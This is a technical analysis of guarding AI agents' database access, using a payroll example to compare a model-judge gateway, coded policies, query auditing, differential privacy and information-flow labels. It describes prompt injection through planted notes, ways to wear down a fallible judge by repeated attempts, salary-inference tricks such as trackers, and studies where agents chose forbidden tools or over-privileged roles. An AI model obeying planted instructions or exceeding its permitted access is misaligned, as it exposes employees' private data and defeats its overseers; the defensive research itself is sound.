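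The database's own permissions apply in addition to these rules. Akeyless' *Database Dynamic Secrets* explains that the administrator can write the SQL statements that create each temporary user, much as in Vault. If those statements grant only read access, PostgreSQL will reject a harmful write even when the model judge allows it. The setup guide omits this step and uses the root account, which has full privileges, to connect to its test database.

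### Three payroll requests

Suppose the payroll secret has three rules (read-only, `totals-only` and `mask-pay`) and the model judge applies them correctly. The analyst wants to know why engineering went over budget, and the agent tries three queries.

| Query | Decision | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| `SELECT department, SUM(salary) FROM payroll GROUP BY department HAVING COUNT(*) >= 5;` | allowed | the total for each department with at least five employees |
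| `SELECT name, salary FROM payroll WHERE department = 'Engineering';` | blocked by `totals-only` | a refusal |
| `SELECT name, notes FROM payroll WHERE department = 'Engineering';` | allowed, then masked by `mask-pay` | names and notes, with pay figures hidden |

The condition at the end of the allowed query excludes small departments, as the rule requires. Without it, a department's total could be one person's salary, and neither the SQL nor the returned figure would show this.

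The gateway blocks the query before it reaches the database. It applies the same rule to the same SQL whether the agent made a mistake or the analyst asked for the salaries.

In the third query, the agent asks only for names and notes, so no input rule applies. But one employee's note includes her agreed raise to 92,000 from May. Nobody could have known this from the SQL, and database permissions on the salary column would not have helped because the figure is in the notes column. The output rule can catch it because the gateway checks the returned text, and the agent receives the note with the figure masked.

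The notes column might also hold the planted instruction to email out every salary. If the agent obeys it, its next query will be much like the second one in the table, and the gateway will block it. But unless the email tool also runs through the gateway, the agent could still send out whatever it had already received. Akeyless says that this kind of check is not a complete defence against prompt injection, and recommends combining it with narrower tools, monitoring and human approval for high-impact actions.

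### What Akeyless leaves unclear

Akeyless does not say whether a program parses any of the rules. Its request diagram shows the input rules as a separate step and includes language models only if AI Quorum is on, which would be consistent with a program checking simple rules first. But according to the accompanying text, one model validates every action by default, and according to the setup guide, the gateway calls a model to evaluate both input and output rules.

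The choice of checker affects even the read-only rule. The rule permits statements that begin with `WITH`, but in PostgreSQL these can go on to delete rows. A program that looked only at the first word would let such a statement through, while one that parsed the whole statement would catch it every time. A model would probably notice the deletion, since the rule also forbids `DELETE`, but might sometimes miss it.

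It is also unclear whether raw results go to the model judge. Akeyless' *Control What AI Agents Can Do at Runtime* promises that regulated data never enters the agent's context, the text its model works from. That promise does not cover the model that does the checking. Something has to read a free-text note to mask a salary in it. If a model at OpenAI or Google does this, unmasked payroll rows leave the customer's network on every such query, even though the gateway runs inside that network. Akeyless's settings for OpenAI include an optional server address, which might let a customer use a model on its own machines, but Akeyless does not describe this use. A customer should find out where raw results go before connecting a payroll table.

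Akeyless also says that it compares each action with the user's original prompt. That check would be valuable because a query can satisfy every written rule and still have nothing to do with what the analyst asked. But Akeyless's documented inputs for `query-db` are the SQL, the secret's path and the agent's identifier, with no field for the analyst's question. The dashboard in the webinar did show the prompt behind each operation, so the gateway must receive it somehow. If the agent supplies the prompt, an agent that has followed an injected instruction might also misreport its task.

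Descriptions of the credential's lifetime differ too. Akeyless said when it announced its Claude integration that the credential expires as soon as the action completes. According to its account of the webinar, short-lived credentials expire after a time the administrator sets, and Akeyless' */dynamic-secret-create-postgresql*, a reference page for programmers, gives a default of 60 minutes. The difference matters less than it would in Vault because the agent never has the password. But with the default setting, an intruder on the gateway's machine might find credentials up to an hour old that still work.

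Some of the secrets in the gateway last much longer than that. Besides dynamic secrets, Runtime Authority supports rotated secrets, short-lived certificates for logging in to servers, and static secrets, which connect agents to outside services through MCP and can contain a fixed API key. A fixed API key is a standing credential wherever the company keeps it, although Akeyless advertises "zero standing credentials". Elsewhere Akeyless acknowledges that such credentials may remain for systems that cannot issue temporary ones. The gateway keeps them away from the agent, which is still an improvement on storing them in a configuration file.

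The product was also still in early access in June 2026, when Akeyless fixed two faults in its output rules, including one in how the gateway evaluated the rules. Akeyless did not say what had gone wrong. A company that relies on `mask-pay` should therefore test it with known salaries and repeat the test after each update.

### Other brokers

Several brokers check both the request and the result, but not all of them use plain-language rules. Formal sells a broker for agents, people and ordinary programs, and its customers write their policies as code, which a program evaluates the same way every time. Formal's *What are Policies?* identifies the language as Rego, which is designed for access rules. The broker evaluates these policies when a connection opens, before each query reaches the database, and after the results come back. Like the Akeyless Gateway, it runs in the customer's own network.

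hoop.dev takes a middle course. An administrator chooses from eight rule types and fills in the details, for example the tables that a query may not touch or a pattern of text that it may not contain. The rules form a deny list, so a query that matches none of them goes through.

| | Akeyless | hoop.dev | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the rules | plain language | ready-made rule types | code |
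| What applies them | a language model, perhaps with a program | a program | a program |
| Before the query runs | allow or block | allow or block | allow, block or rewrite |
| After the results return | block or mask | filter or redact | filter, mask or decrypt |

Formal can rewrite queries, which would be useful for payroll. If the agent's query doesn't exclude small departments, Akeyless can only refuse it, and the agent has to try again. A Formal policy could add the missing condition and run the corrected query.

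Rules that a program applies are predictable, but they cover only what their authors thought of. One of Formal's sample policies tries to prevent writes to production databases by blocking `INSERT`, `UPDATE`, `DELETE` and `DROP`. It omits `TRUNCATE`, which empties a table, so a company that copied the sample unchanged would need another rule to block that command. Similarly, a text pattern that blocks any query containing the word "salary" would miss `SELECT * FROM payroll`, which returns every column without naming one. A model judge that knew the table's columns would have a good chance of catching that query.

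A broker can also use both methods. In Claw Patrol, a gateway from the software company Deno, an administrator writes conditions that a program checks against each parsed request. According to *Rules*, a page of its documentation, the gateway can allow a matching request, deny it, or send it for approval to a model, a person or both, and every approver has to agree. With such a gateway, the payroll company could have a program refuse every write and send only the queries that touch the payroll table to a model judge.

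## The case for limiting what an agent learns over a whole session

The analyst can work out a colleague's salary by combining two answers, even if neither contains it. This is possible even when the broker applies its rules perfectly, so that the model judge never misreads a query and `mask-pay` hides every figure that gives one person's pay. This is the statistical inference that Saltzer and Schroeder excluded from their tutorial.

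### One salary from two totals

The legal department has 12 employees, one of whom joined in 2026, and the payroll table records when each person was hired. The analyst asks how much recent hiring has added to the legal budget. The agent runs two queries and subtracts one result from the other.

| Query | People covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total pay of the legal department | 12 | 1,020,000 |
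| Total pay of legal employees hired before 2026 | 11 | 935,000 |
| Difference | 1 | 85,000 |

The difference between the two totals is the new hire's salary. (It happens to equal the department's average, but the subtraction works for any salary.) Each query is a single read-only statement that returns a total for more than five people. Neither result gives one person's pay, so the output rule masks nothing. This can happen without anyone intending harm, since the analyst asked a reasonable budget question. The gateway checks the rows sent to the agent, but not what the agent then writes.

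A strict judge might block the query for the 11 because it covers only part of a department. That would also stop analysts from asking about new hires. An analyst could still work out the new hire's pay by asking for the whole department's total the day before that person joined the payroll and again the day after. The database view of department totals has the same weakness.

### Why the check needs a memory

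In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping it before a forbidden one. He modelled the monitor as an automaton, a machine that is always in one of a set of states. If the automaton has a permitted move for the program's next step, the step goes ahead and the state may change. Otherwise, the monitor stops the program.

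One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in a "no file read" state, which permits sending. Reading a file moves it to a "file read" state, where sending is forbidden. A monitor with only one state can't express this rule, because it must always treat identical requests the same way. Such a monitor is memoryless, and so is a broker that judges each payroll query on its own. A monitor whose decisions depend on earlier steps is history-aware. Basin and colleagues (2012) confirm that Schneider's monitors can enforce access rules based on history.

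For payroll, the state could be a list of the groups whose totals the analyst has already received. The broker could then refuse any total whose group differs from an earlier one by fewer than five people. After answering for the 12, it would refuse to answer for the 11. But three totals can defeat this rule. The analyst asks for the total pay of 13 people, then for the totals of two separate groups of six within the 13. Subtracting the two smaller totals from the first gives the thirteenth person's salary, even though any two of the groups differ by at least seven people.

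Schneider also proved a limit that more memory doesn't remove. A monitor observes one run of a program, but what somebody can infer from that run depends on what would have happened in others. For example, an analyst who gets the answer 85,000 learns nothing about a salary if the system would have given that answer whatever the salary was. So no monitor can exactly enforce the policy "the analyst learns nothing about individual pay". It can only enforce a stricter rule, such as one on overlapping groups, which may also block harmless requests.

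### Trackers

Many database designers once thought that a minimum group size kept individual records confidential. Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979) showed in *The Tracker* that users can almost always get round it. A tracker is a condition that adds other people to a small group, and the user then subtracts their contribution. In the payroll example, the people added are the 11 longer-serving employees.

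That tracker works for only one target, while a general tracker works for anybody the user can describe. Suppose a company of 200 people refuses to give totals for groups of fewer than 5 people or more than 195, the upper limit being there so that nobody can subtract a large group's total from the whole company's. The user picks any condition that splits the staff roughly in half, such as working at head office, and asks for four totals.

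| Group | People | Total pay |
|---|---|---|
| Head office | 100 | 8,200,000 |
| Everyone else | 100 | 7,900,000 |
| Head office, plus the new legal hire | 100 | 8,200,000 |
| Everyone else, plus the new legal hire | 101 | 7,985,000 |

The two totals that mention the new hire add up to 16,185,000 and the other two to 16,100,000. The difference is again 85,000. If T is the condition that splits the staff, the general formula is:

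**pay(target) = pay(target or T) + pay(target or not T) − pay(T) − pay(not T)**

The user doesn't need to know where the new hire works, because adding them changes exactly one of the two halves. The user can reuse the totals for the halves, so each further salary takes only two more queries. A person might find this tedious, but an agent that writes its own SQL could work through a whole department in seconds.

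### Reconstruction from inexact answers

A company might hope to stop this by rounding its totals. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, studied how inexact the answers must be. They treated a database as a string of n bits, one for each person, where a bit might be 1 if that person earns more than 80,000 and 0 otherwise. A query picks any subset of people and returns the number of ones among them, with some error.

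If no answer is wrong by more than E, an attacker with unlimited time could ask about every subset, then search for a string of bits that fits all the answers to within E. That string can be wrong about at most 4E people. For the group whose true bit is 1 but whose guessed bit is 0, the true count is the size of the group and the guessed count is zero. The answer the attacker received is within E of both, so the group has at most 2E members. The same limit applies to the group whose true bit is 0 but whose guessed bit is 1. With 1,000 employees and errors of at most 10, the attacker would be right about at least 960 of them.

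Nobody can ask about every subset of 1,000 people, but Dinur and Nissim also gave a practical attack. It works unless the errors in the answers are at least of the order of √n, where n is the number of people. For a company of 10,000, that is 100. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* reports that the attacker needs only a modestly large number of simple queries, and quotes a textbook by Dwork and Roth: "Giving overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy."

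These attacks assume that the user can choose groups freely. A payroll analyst can do so if the rules allow queries for the combined pay of a list of named people, and `totals-only` doesn't clearly forbid them. Forbidding filters on names would make the attacks harder, but combinations of department, hiring date and job title can pick out many people almost as well.

### When a refusal gives the answer away

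A history-aware broker can check each new query against all the earlier ones before answering it, whereas a log review happens afterward. This technique is called query auditing. For totals, the check uses linear algebra. The program writes each query as a row with a 1 for every employee it covers and a 0 for everyone else. In the legal department, the first query is a row of twelve ones, and the second is eleven ones and a zero. Subtracting the second from the first leaves a single 1, for the new hire. The program refuses a query if any combination of its row with the earlier rows isolates one person. This catches the subtraction, the three overlapping groups and the general tracker.

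The check doesn't catch everything. It allows a total of two people's pay because the total isolates neither person, but an analyst who is one of the two can subtract their own pay to find the other's. A company would therefore combine the check with a minimum group size.

Refusals can also leak information. *Simulatable Auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) studies this problem. Suppose the analyst learns that the highest salary among Ana, Ben and Carla is 92,000, then asks for the highest among Ana and Ben. If either of them earns 92,000, the answer is 92,000 again, which doesn't identify who earns it, so the program answers. If only Carla earns that much, the answer would be lower and would reveal her salary, so the program refuses. The analyst can then work out Carla's salary from the refusal.

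The remedy is a simulatable auditing program, which decides whether to refuse a query using only the queries and its earlier answers, without looking at the data. The analyst could have predicted every refusal and so learns nothing from it. In the example, the program has to refuse the second question no matter who earns the most, because some possible salaries would make the answer revealing. As a result, the company loses some answers that would have been harmless. The check on totals is already simulatable because it uses lists of people, not their salaries. But an output rule that withholds a result because of what the result contains has the same weakness as the program that exposed Carla.

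### A fixed set of reviewed queries

The company can avoid auditing arbitrary SQL by allowing only predefined queries. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that only chooses from a list of predefined actions, such as SQL queries with placeholders that it fills in. The results never return to the model, so a note planted in the payroll table can't influence it. Engineers can also review the list as a whole, since five fixed queries make only ten pairs to check for a revealing difference.

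The placeholders need the same scrutiny. If a query on the list totals the pay of a department's employees hired before a given date, an analyst who can enter any date can run it twice and subtract to find a new hire's pay. Even a query with no placeholders gives a new answer when somebody joins or gets a raise. The company could publish totals quarterly and hold back a department's new figure until the pay of at least five people has changed.

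As with database views, the cost is flexibility. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that the agent will refuse reasonable requests that nobody foresaw.

They suggest a looser design for an agent that queries SQL databases. One of their sample requests is for the distribution of salaries in a department. The model first writes the queries and analysis code, and ordinary code then processes the results without showing them to the model. The agent can answer new questions, but it can't look at the data, see that its query didn't answer the question and try again. The design also targets planted instructions rather than curious users, so an analyst could still ask for code that performs the subtraction.

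### A running budget for disclosure

Another option is to let the agent write its own queries but limit how much they reveal in total. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PLANTWIN*, built such a disclosure budget for agents whose planning model runs in the cloud while the user's files stay on a local machine. The model receives only a description of each file, made up of fields such as its type and purpose. A local gatekeeper program charges for every new field. After T turns, the amount spent on an object o is:

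**B(o) = Δ₁(o) + Δ₂(o) + … + Δ_T(o)**

Here Δₜ(o) is the combined weight of the fields that the model received for the first time at turn t, so repeated fields add nothing. The gatekeeper releases more only if the new total stays within the object's threshold, τ(o). A file's type has a weight of 0.5, its sensitivity level 1, its purpose 2 and each link to another file 3, because links are highly identifying. With a threshold of 6, for example, the model could receive the type, sensitivity level and purpose, for a total of 3.5. A link would bring the total to 6.5, so the gatekeeper would refuse to release it.

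Yu and colleagues tested how well the fields identify a file by having an attacker match a description to one of 15 files. The attacker succeeded 33.5% of the time from the type alone, 78.6% from the type and purpose, and 94.1% from all the fields. This is good evidence that details that are harmless alone can identify a file when combined. They ran the test only without the budget, so it doesn't show how well the budget works.

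The evaluation measured how much the limits lower the agent's scores. Plans scored 0.801 out of 1 with either the full budget or three-quarters of it, but 0.639 with half and 0.513 with a quarter. When Yu and colleagues let usage accumulate over 58 tasks, the agent used up its budgets in all ten subject areas. The average score fell only from 0.773 to 0.767, but the score for coding tasks, which kept returning to the same files, fell from 0.753 to 0.520. The work of a payroll agent that gets questions about the same departments every week would be more like the coding tasks than the average task.

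A payroll budget can't copy PlanTwin's charges, because it has to reflect what somebody could infer. Under PlanTwin's method, a department total would not be charged, since it contains no field about any one employee. The company could instead charge each total to everyone it covers. But subtracting the total for the 11 colleagues from the total that includes the new hire reveals the new hire's salary, and the colleagues would be charged twice while the new hire would be charged only once.

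Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MNC*, try this for agents that exchange messages. Their system estimates the risk that everything disclosed so far gives away a protected fact, and deducts any increase caused by a new message from a budget. They ran 600 trials at each of five budget sizes, in tasks where agents had to coordinate while keeping some facts private. They measured leakage as the gain in accuracy that the most successful of five attackers got from reading the agents' internal messages as well as the final output.

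| Budget | Tasks completed | Attacker's gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42.1% | 1.2 points |
| 0.2 | 49.2% | 2.1 points |
| 0.5 | 54.8% | 3.5 points |
| 1.0 | 56.7% | 4.8 points |
| 2.0 | 56.5% | 6.2 points |

Raising the budget above 1.0 leaked more without completing more tasks. These figures depend on the risk estimate, and an estimator trained on messages between agents might not recognise a tracker. For payroll totals, query auditing with linear algebra would be more reliable.

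*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) found that most first-time disclosures came early in an interaction, with no sustained accumulation. A budget large enough for a long session may therefore take effect too late, as with the payroll subtraction, which needs only two queries.

### Noise in the answers

Differential privacy limits inference by adding random noise to answers. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in agents that work with data, describe the guarantee as an output distribution that barely changes when one record is added or removed. Formally, a randomised method M has ε-differential privacy if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ by one person's record and any set S of possible answers:

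**Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]**

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 1, any answer is at most about 2.7 times as likely with the new hire's record as without it.

The standard method for totals draws noise from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero. Its scale, which is also the average size of the error, is:

**scale = sensitivity / ε**

Sensitivity is the most that one person's record can change the answer. If the company counts any salary above 200,000 as 200,000, the sensitivity of a pay total is 200,000. Without a cap, one salary could change the total by any amount, and no fixed level of noise would be enough to hide it.

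The values of ε add up over successive queries. If ten queries split a total budget of ε = 1 equally, each gets 0.1, so each answer has ten times as much noise as the answer to a single query that used the whole budget.

| Group | Total pay | Average error, one query | Average error, ten queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal department, 12 people | 1,020,000 | 200,000 (20%) | 2,000,000 (196%) |
| Whole company, 5,000 people | 425,000,000 | 200,000 (0.05%) | 2,000,000 (0.5%) |

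The noise protects the new hire well. If the two queries in the subtraction share a budget of 1, their difference is 85,000 plus noise with a standard deviation of 800,000. But the noise also makes the legal department's total useless for budgeting. Reducing the average error to about 1% would require an ε of about 20, which would make the privacy guarantee very weak because its bound would be e^20, or nearly 500 million.

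Careful design can make the privacy budget last longer. A single query for the totals of all departments uses no more of it than a query for one, because each employee belongs to only one department. The broker can also store its answers and reuse them for repeated questions, which stops an analyst from averaging the noise away. Even so, agents use the budget wastefully because they run exploratory queries and retry failed ones. Lahjouji and Colaco consider it an open problem to account for the budget over a whole session rather than for each query.

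Critics rightly object that noise spoils exact look-ups. The head of human resources needs an employee's actual salary, and an accountant matching the payroll to a bank statement needs the exact total. Differential privacy isn't meant for these tasks, so those users would need a separate secret, like `/payroll/hr`, that returns exact answers. The privacy guarantee covers only the noisy answers, so an analyst who can also get exact totals from a monthly finance report can subtract those totals instead.

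### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, such as "individual pay, human resources only", and copies it to anything computed from that data. Before the agent sends data out, a program checks whether the data's label permits the destination. FIDES (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) labels data by how confidential it is and how far the agent should trust it. In CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), the model turns the user's request into a program before it reads any outside data. The system then tracks where each value in that program may go.

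Both are strong defences against the note that tells the agent to email every salary to an outside address. In FIDES, the salaries carry a label that forbids the email, even if the model follows the note. In CaMeL, the note also arrives too late to add a step to the program.

Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control to anyone who can adopt only one advanced mechanism. It was the only one in their survey that covered both leaks that build up over several steps and inferences across sessions. For payroll, that coverage depends on the rule for removing labels. A department total inherits the label of the salaries in it, so the analyst can't see any totals until a trusted program removes the label, a step called declassification. If the program removed the label from every total covering five or more people, it would release the totals for both the 12 and the 11, and the analyst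 could subtract one from the other. To prevent that, the declassification rule needs the same record of past answers that query auditing uses.

Labels can also block legitimate work. Once the agent has read a confidential note, a cautious system has to treat everything the agent writes afterwards as confidential, even a harmless summary of overtime rules. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe one remedy, in which a second model with no tools reads the sensitive text and stores its result in a variable. The main model can pass the variable on without seeing its contents, so the label stays on the variable and not on the whole conversation. But the main model then can't use the text to choose its next step.

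Labels have an advantage after an answer has left the database. Xu and colleagues released the same text with and without enforced limits on forwarding, logging and storage. The limits reduced the share of forbidden later uses that succeeded from 99.9% to 0.4%, and 99.6% of legitimate deliveries still arrived. Such limits could stop the payroll agent from keeping a total from Monday's conversation in memory until Friday, when another question might make that total revealing.

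### Forbidden pairs of actions

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a simpler kind of memory. A gateway records the types of action an agent has taken in a session, and a policy lists pairs that must not both occur, such as reading confidential data and sending a message outside the company. This resembles Schneider's rule about files and messages. The policy can also forbid longer sequences, such as reading a document, copying it to a shared file and then sending that file to a colleague.

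Muruaga proves that if the list covers every forbidden outcome, no sequence of allowed actions can produce one. The lists can be short, with three to nine pairs for each kind of work he tested. With a complete list, the gateway blocked all 544 data-stealing cases in InjecAgent, a set of tests with planted instructions, but 39.9% of them succeeded when one pair was missing.

He also used AgentDojo, which simulates office work, banking, travel booking and workplace chat. He inserted the attacker's action directly into the agent's sequence of tool calls so that the results would not depend on the model's judgement. Across the four settings, data theft succeeded in 75–100% of cases without the gateway and in none with it. In separate runs, the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused everything that needed approval, and by 8.6 points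 when a simulated person could approve such requests. A payroll agent that reads salaries and then emails the totals to an outside accountant would have the same problem unless its declared task allowed that combination.

A rule that forbids pairs of actions is too coarse to stop the subtraction. Both queries count as "read", and the gateway doesn't examine the SQL, so the rule could only limit the analyst to one payroll query per session. The company could define narrower types, such as "read a whole department's total" and "read part of a department's total", and forbid that pair. This would stop the analyst from comparing the total for all 12 people with the total for 11, but the analyst could still ask for the whole department's total before and after somebody joins.

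### Questions divided between people

Any control that checks past requests must specify whose requests to check. If the broker keeps a separate record for each analyst, one analyst can ask about the 12, another can ask about the 11, and neither record looks suspicious. One person can do the same with two accounts. If the record lasts only for a session, a user can evade the control by starting a new conversation. Muruaga tested this by reading data in one session and sending it in another, and his gateway allowed it.

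The broker can instead keep one record for the payroll table, shared by everyone who queries it. PlanTwin similarly ties each budget to an object rather than to whoever asks about it. But if an analyst asks many questions in January, colleagues' queries could then be refused in February, and someone who wanted to disrupt the budget process could deliberately use up the allowance. A company might compromise by treating each team as a single user, assuming that teammates are the most likely to compare answers.

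A record of queries doesn't include what an analyst already knows. Somebody who has seen the legal department's old total in last year's budget needs only one query to find the new hire's salary. Differential privacy is the only one of these controls whose protection still holds in that case, because it limits what the noisy answers add, whatever the analyst knew beforehand. The noise is too large for a department of 12, but for a single query on a division of 300 people with the same average pay, it would be less than 1% of the total. If analysts can budget with groups of that size, the company may not need to give them totals for small departments.

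## Whether a language model should judge the rules

Akeyless uses a language model to apply rules written in plain language, while Formal's customers write their policy in code, which a program applies. The payroll company therefore has to choose between the risk that a model misjudges a query and the risk that a program correctly applies a badly written rule.

### The case for a model judge

A plain-language rule is quick to write, and a payroll manager who doesn't know SQL can read it and object to it. It also covers cases that nobody listed. If a note mentions a raise "to ninety-two thousand", a pattern that looks for digits will miss it, while a judge applying `mask-pay` will probably catch it. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper on such checks, treats this as a real limit on programs, because only a fallible judge can decide whether a text contains personal information.

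A judge can also compare an action with what the user asked for. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model checks risky actions before they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which somebody asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent chose a cloud role with full administrative control, and the judge caught the mismatch. A program would have needed an existing rule about that role to catch it.

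Companies that reject model judges often rely on people to approve each action, and people get careless. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and inserted one dangerous command into each person's approval prompts. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while a model judge blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts refused it about 5% of the time. The testers had less at stake than people working on their own company's systems, but the gap is so wide that a judge almost certainly catches more dangerous commands than a distracted person does. The study did not compare the judge with a program.

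### The case for policy in code

An engineer can test a coded rule, like a Vault policy, and rely on the results, but a model judge may change its answer when its supplier updates the model or somebody rewords the rule. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tests the effect of rewording by giving judges rewritten versions of a policy. A company with plain-language rules should run the same test on them.

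A program that applies fixed rules also can't be persuaded to ignore them. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that this matters more than any measured error rate. A language model receives trusted instructions and untrusted text as one stream of words, and nothing in the stream reliably marks which is which. Some text can therefore make the model treat data as an instruction, and the same is true of a second model that reads that text to check the first. Bhattarai and Vu compare this with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers solved that problem by sending commands and data separately rather than by making databases detect suspicious text. Bhattarai and Vu accept that model judges reduce the number of successful attacks, and that coded boundaries don't prevent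 harm done through permitted actions.

How far their argument applies depends on what the judge reads. For `totals-only`, the judge needs only the rule and the SQL. For `mask-pay`, it has to read the employees' notes, which could contain instructions aimed at it.

Code also resists repeated attempts better than a language model does. If a model judging requests misses 10% of forbidden ones, and its mistakes are unrelated from one attempt to the next, an analyst who tries ten times has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of succeeding at least once. A program gives the same answer each time a request is repeated, although a different request may succeed if the rule's author forgot to cover it.

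*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) measured how often agents break rules that a program could have enforced. Agents did so in 20–78% of runs when the rules were not coded. Coding the rules made these violations impossible, and the agents did at least as well at their tasks. This is a good reason to put a requirement into code wherever code can express it. The finding does not apply to requirements such as `mask-pay`, which code can express only roughly.

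### How Progent applies policy in code

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks every tool call an agent makes against a set of rules. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, the values the agent passes to it. For example, a rule might allow the agent to email only one address.

1. A language model reads the user's task and the list of available tools, then writes a policy for that task. At this stage it has seen no outside text.
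2. When the agent calls a tool, a program compares the call with the rules for that tool. Rules that forbid a call take effect before rules that allow one, and the program blocks any call that no rule allows.
3. After blocking a call, Progent can stop the agent, ask the user or send the agent an explanation so that it can try something else.
4. After a call that runs, a model decides whether the policy may need an update, without seeing the result of the call. If it decides that an update is needed, it reads the result and proposes a new policy.
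5. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the old policy P with the new policy P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the update takes effect automatically only when:

**A(P′) ⊆ A(P)**

In other words, the new policy may remove permissions but not add any. An update that allows something new needs approval.

Suppose a user tells an agent to carry out the tasks in an email, and one task is to summarize recent messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent needs tools that its first policy didn't allow, so the update goes to an approver. Once the agent learns the user's Slack name, Progent narrows the policy to allow messages only to that name, and this change needs no approval. If another email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the model may be tricked into proposing a rule that allows it. But the solver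 will detect that this adds a permission, and the approver can refuse it. Progent thus lets a model write the policy but requires approval for any later change that loosens it.

On AgentDojo, the simulated office tasks that Muruaga also used, planted instructions succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another set of tests, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Both results are now mainly of historical interest because the agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The later Claude Sonnet 4 followed only 6.8% of planted instructions on AgentDojo with no protection, and 0.5% with Progent.

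In these tests, every request for new permissions was approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so the reviewer's workload was small.

The payroll company couldn't use Progent unchanged. Shi and colleagues assume that the user is honest, and Progent derives its policy from the user's request. An analyst who asked for a colleague's salary could therefore get a policy that allows the query. Progent supports fixed rules that override the task's policy, and the company would have to write such rules to prevent this. Progent also checks tool calls but not the text they return, so it has no equivalent of `mask-pay`.

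### One payroll rule in both forms

The plain-language rule `totals-only` allows the salary column only in totals for departments with at least five employees.

A Progent rule can't do much with the broker's `query-db` tool, because the agent's SQL arrives as a single piece of text. Progent can match text against a pattern, but SQL offers many ways to write the same query. An engineer would do better to replace the tool with a narrower one, `payroll_total`, which takes a column to group by and a minimum group size, then writes the SQL itself. In a simplified version of Progent's notation, the rule is:

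```
allow payroll_total when {
    group_by == "department" and 5 <= min_employees
}
```

Progent would then block `query-db` altogether, since no rule allows it.

| Request | Model judge, plain-language rules | Program, coded rule |
|---|---|---|
| Department totals without small departments | should allow | allows |
| Names and salaries in engineering | should block | blocks |
| The same, with a claim that a director approved it | should block, but might believe the claim if it sees it | blocks, because the tool has no place for the claim |
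| Effect of overtime on engineering's total pay | can allow | blocks until an engineer extends the tool |
| Employees' notes, one of which mentions a raise | can allow, with the raise masked | blocks, because the tool does not return notes |
| A department's total before and after somebody joins | allows both | allows both |

The coded rule is more dependable on requests that its author foresaw, but the judge is more useful on the others. Neither stops the analyst from subtracting one total from another, because putting a rule into code doesn't make it keep track of earlier requests. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) makes the same point with bank transfers, where a rule that limits the size of each transfer can't detect a large one split into several small ones.

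### Models that police themselves

Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, tested whether an agent obeys an access list when the same model has to read the list and choose the tools. This is some of the evidence that people cite against model judges, but it addresses a different question. Uppala built a collection of 507 tools and wrote 200 tasks that tempted the agent to use a tool outside its job, for example by claiming special authority. He tested each of three models on these tasks under three conditions.

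| Model | No guidance | Told which tools it may use | Proxy hides forbidden tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The figures show how often the model chose a forbidden tool. The proxy, a program between the agent and its tools, removes forbidden tools from the list before the model receives it, then checks each call in case the model names one anyway. The zeros therefore result from the design and would be the same for any model.

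The other figures probably overstate the danger, because the model had to choose a tool in that test. In a separate test, Uppala let the models decline. Given 100 requests that its permitted tools couldn't satisfy, and only the written list to guide it, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no tool call 99% of the time. But Llama 3.1 8B made no call just 13% of the time, so a company can't assume that its own model will decline such requests.

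*Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in models that write SQL. It added roles and permissions to three existing collections of database questions, producing 21,502 test cases. Telling a model what the user's role permits did not reliably stop it from writing forbidden queries. Sometimes the model reasoned correctly about the rules and then wrote a query that broke them.

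Both studies are good evidence against relying on the payroll agent to enforce the rules on itself. They don't test a separate judge, which has no task of its own to finish and can decide without reading the agent's justifications. Uppala's proxy wouldn't solve the payroll problem, because the permitted and forbidden queries both use `query-db`, and the proxy can't hide a tool for one query and show it for another.

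### What separate judges get wrong

Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, ran the test closest to the payroll case. One model wrote an SQL query without considering permissions, and a second checked the query against the user's permissions. They compared this pair with a single model that did both jobs. They scored refusals with F1, a measure that is high only if the system refuses most forbidden requests and few permitted ones. With GPT-4o-mini and no worked examples, adding the separate check raised F1 from 0.797 to 0.877 on one set of questions and from 0.701 to 0.852 on the other.

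Separating the jobs clearly helped, but the judge still let through about 14% of forbidden requests in the first collection and 5% in the second, where more than a fifth of its refusals were wrong. Longer policies made every system less reliable. The models were small and are now old, so current ones would probably do better. But Klisura and colleagues got the correct answers from an ordinary program that compared tables and columns with the role's permissions, so a company could use that program instead of a model for rules of that kind.

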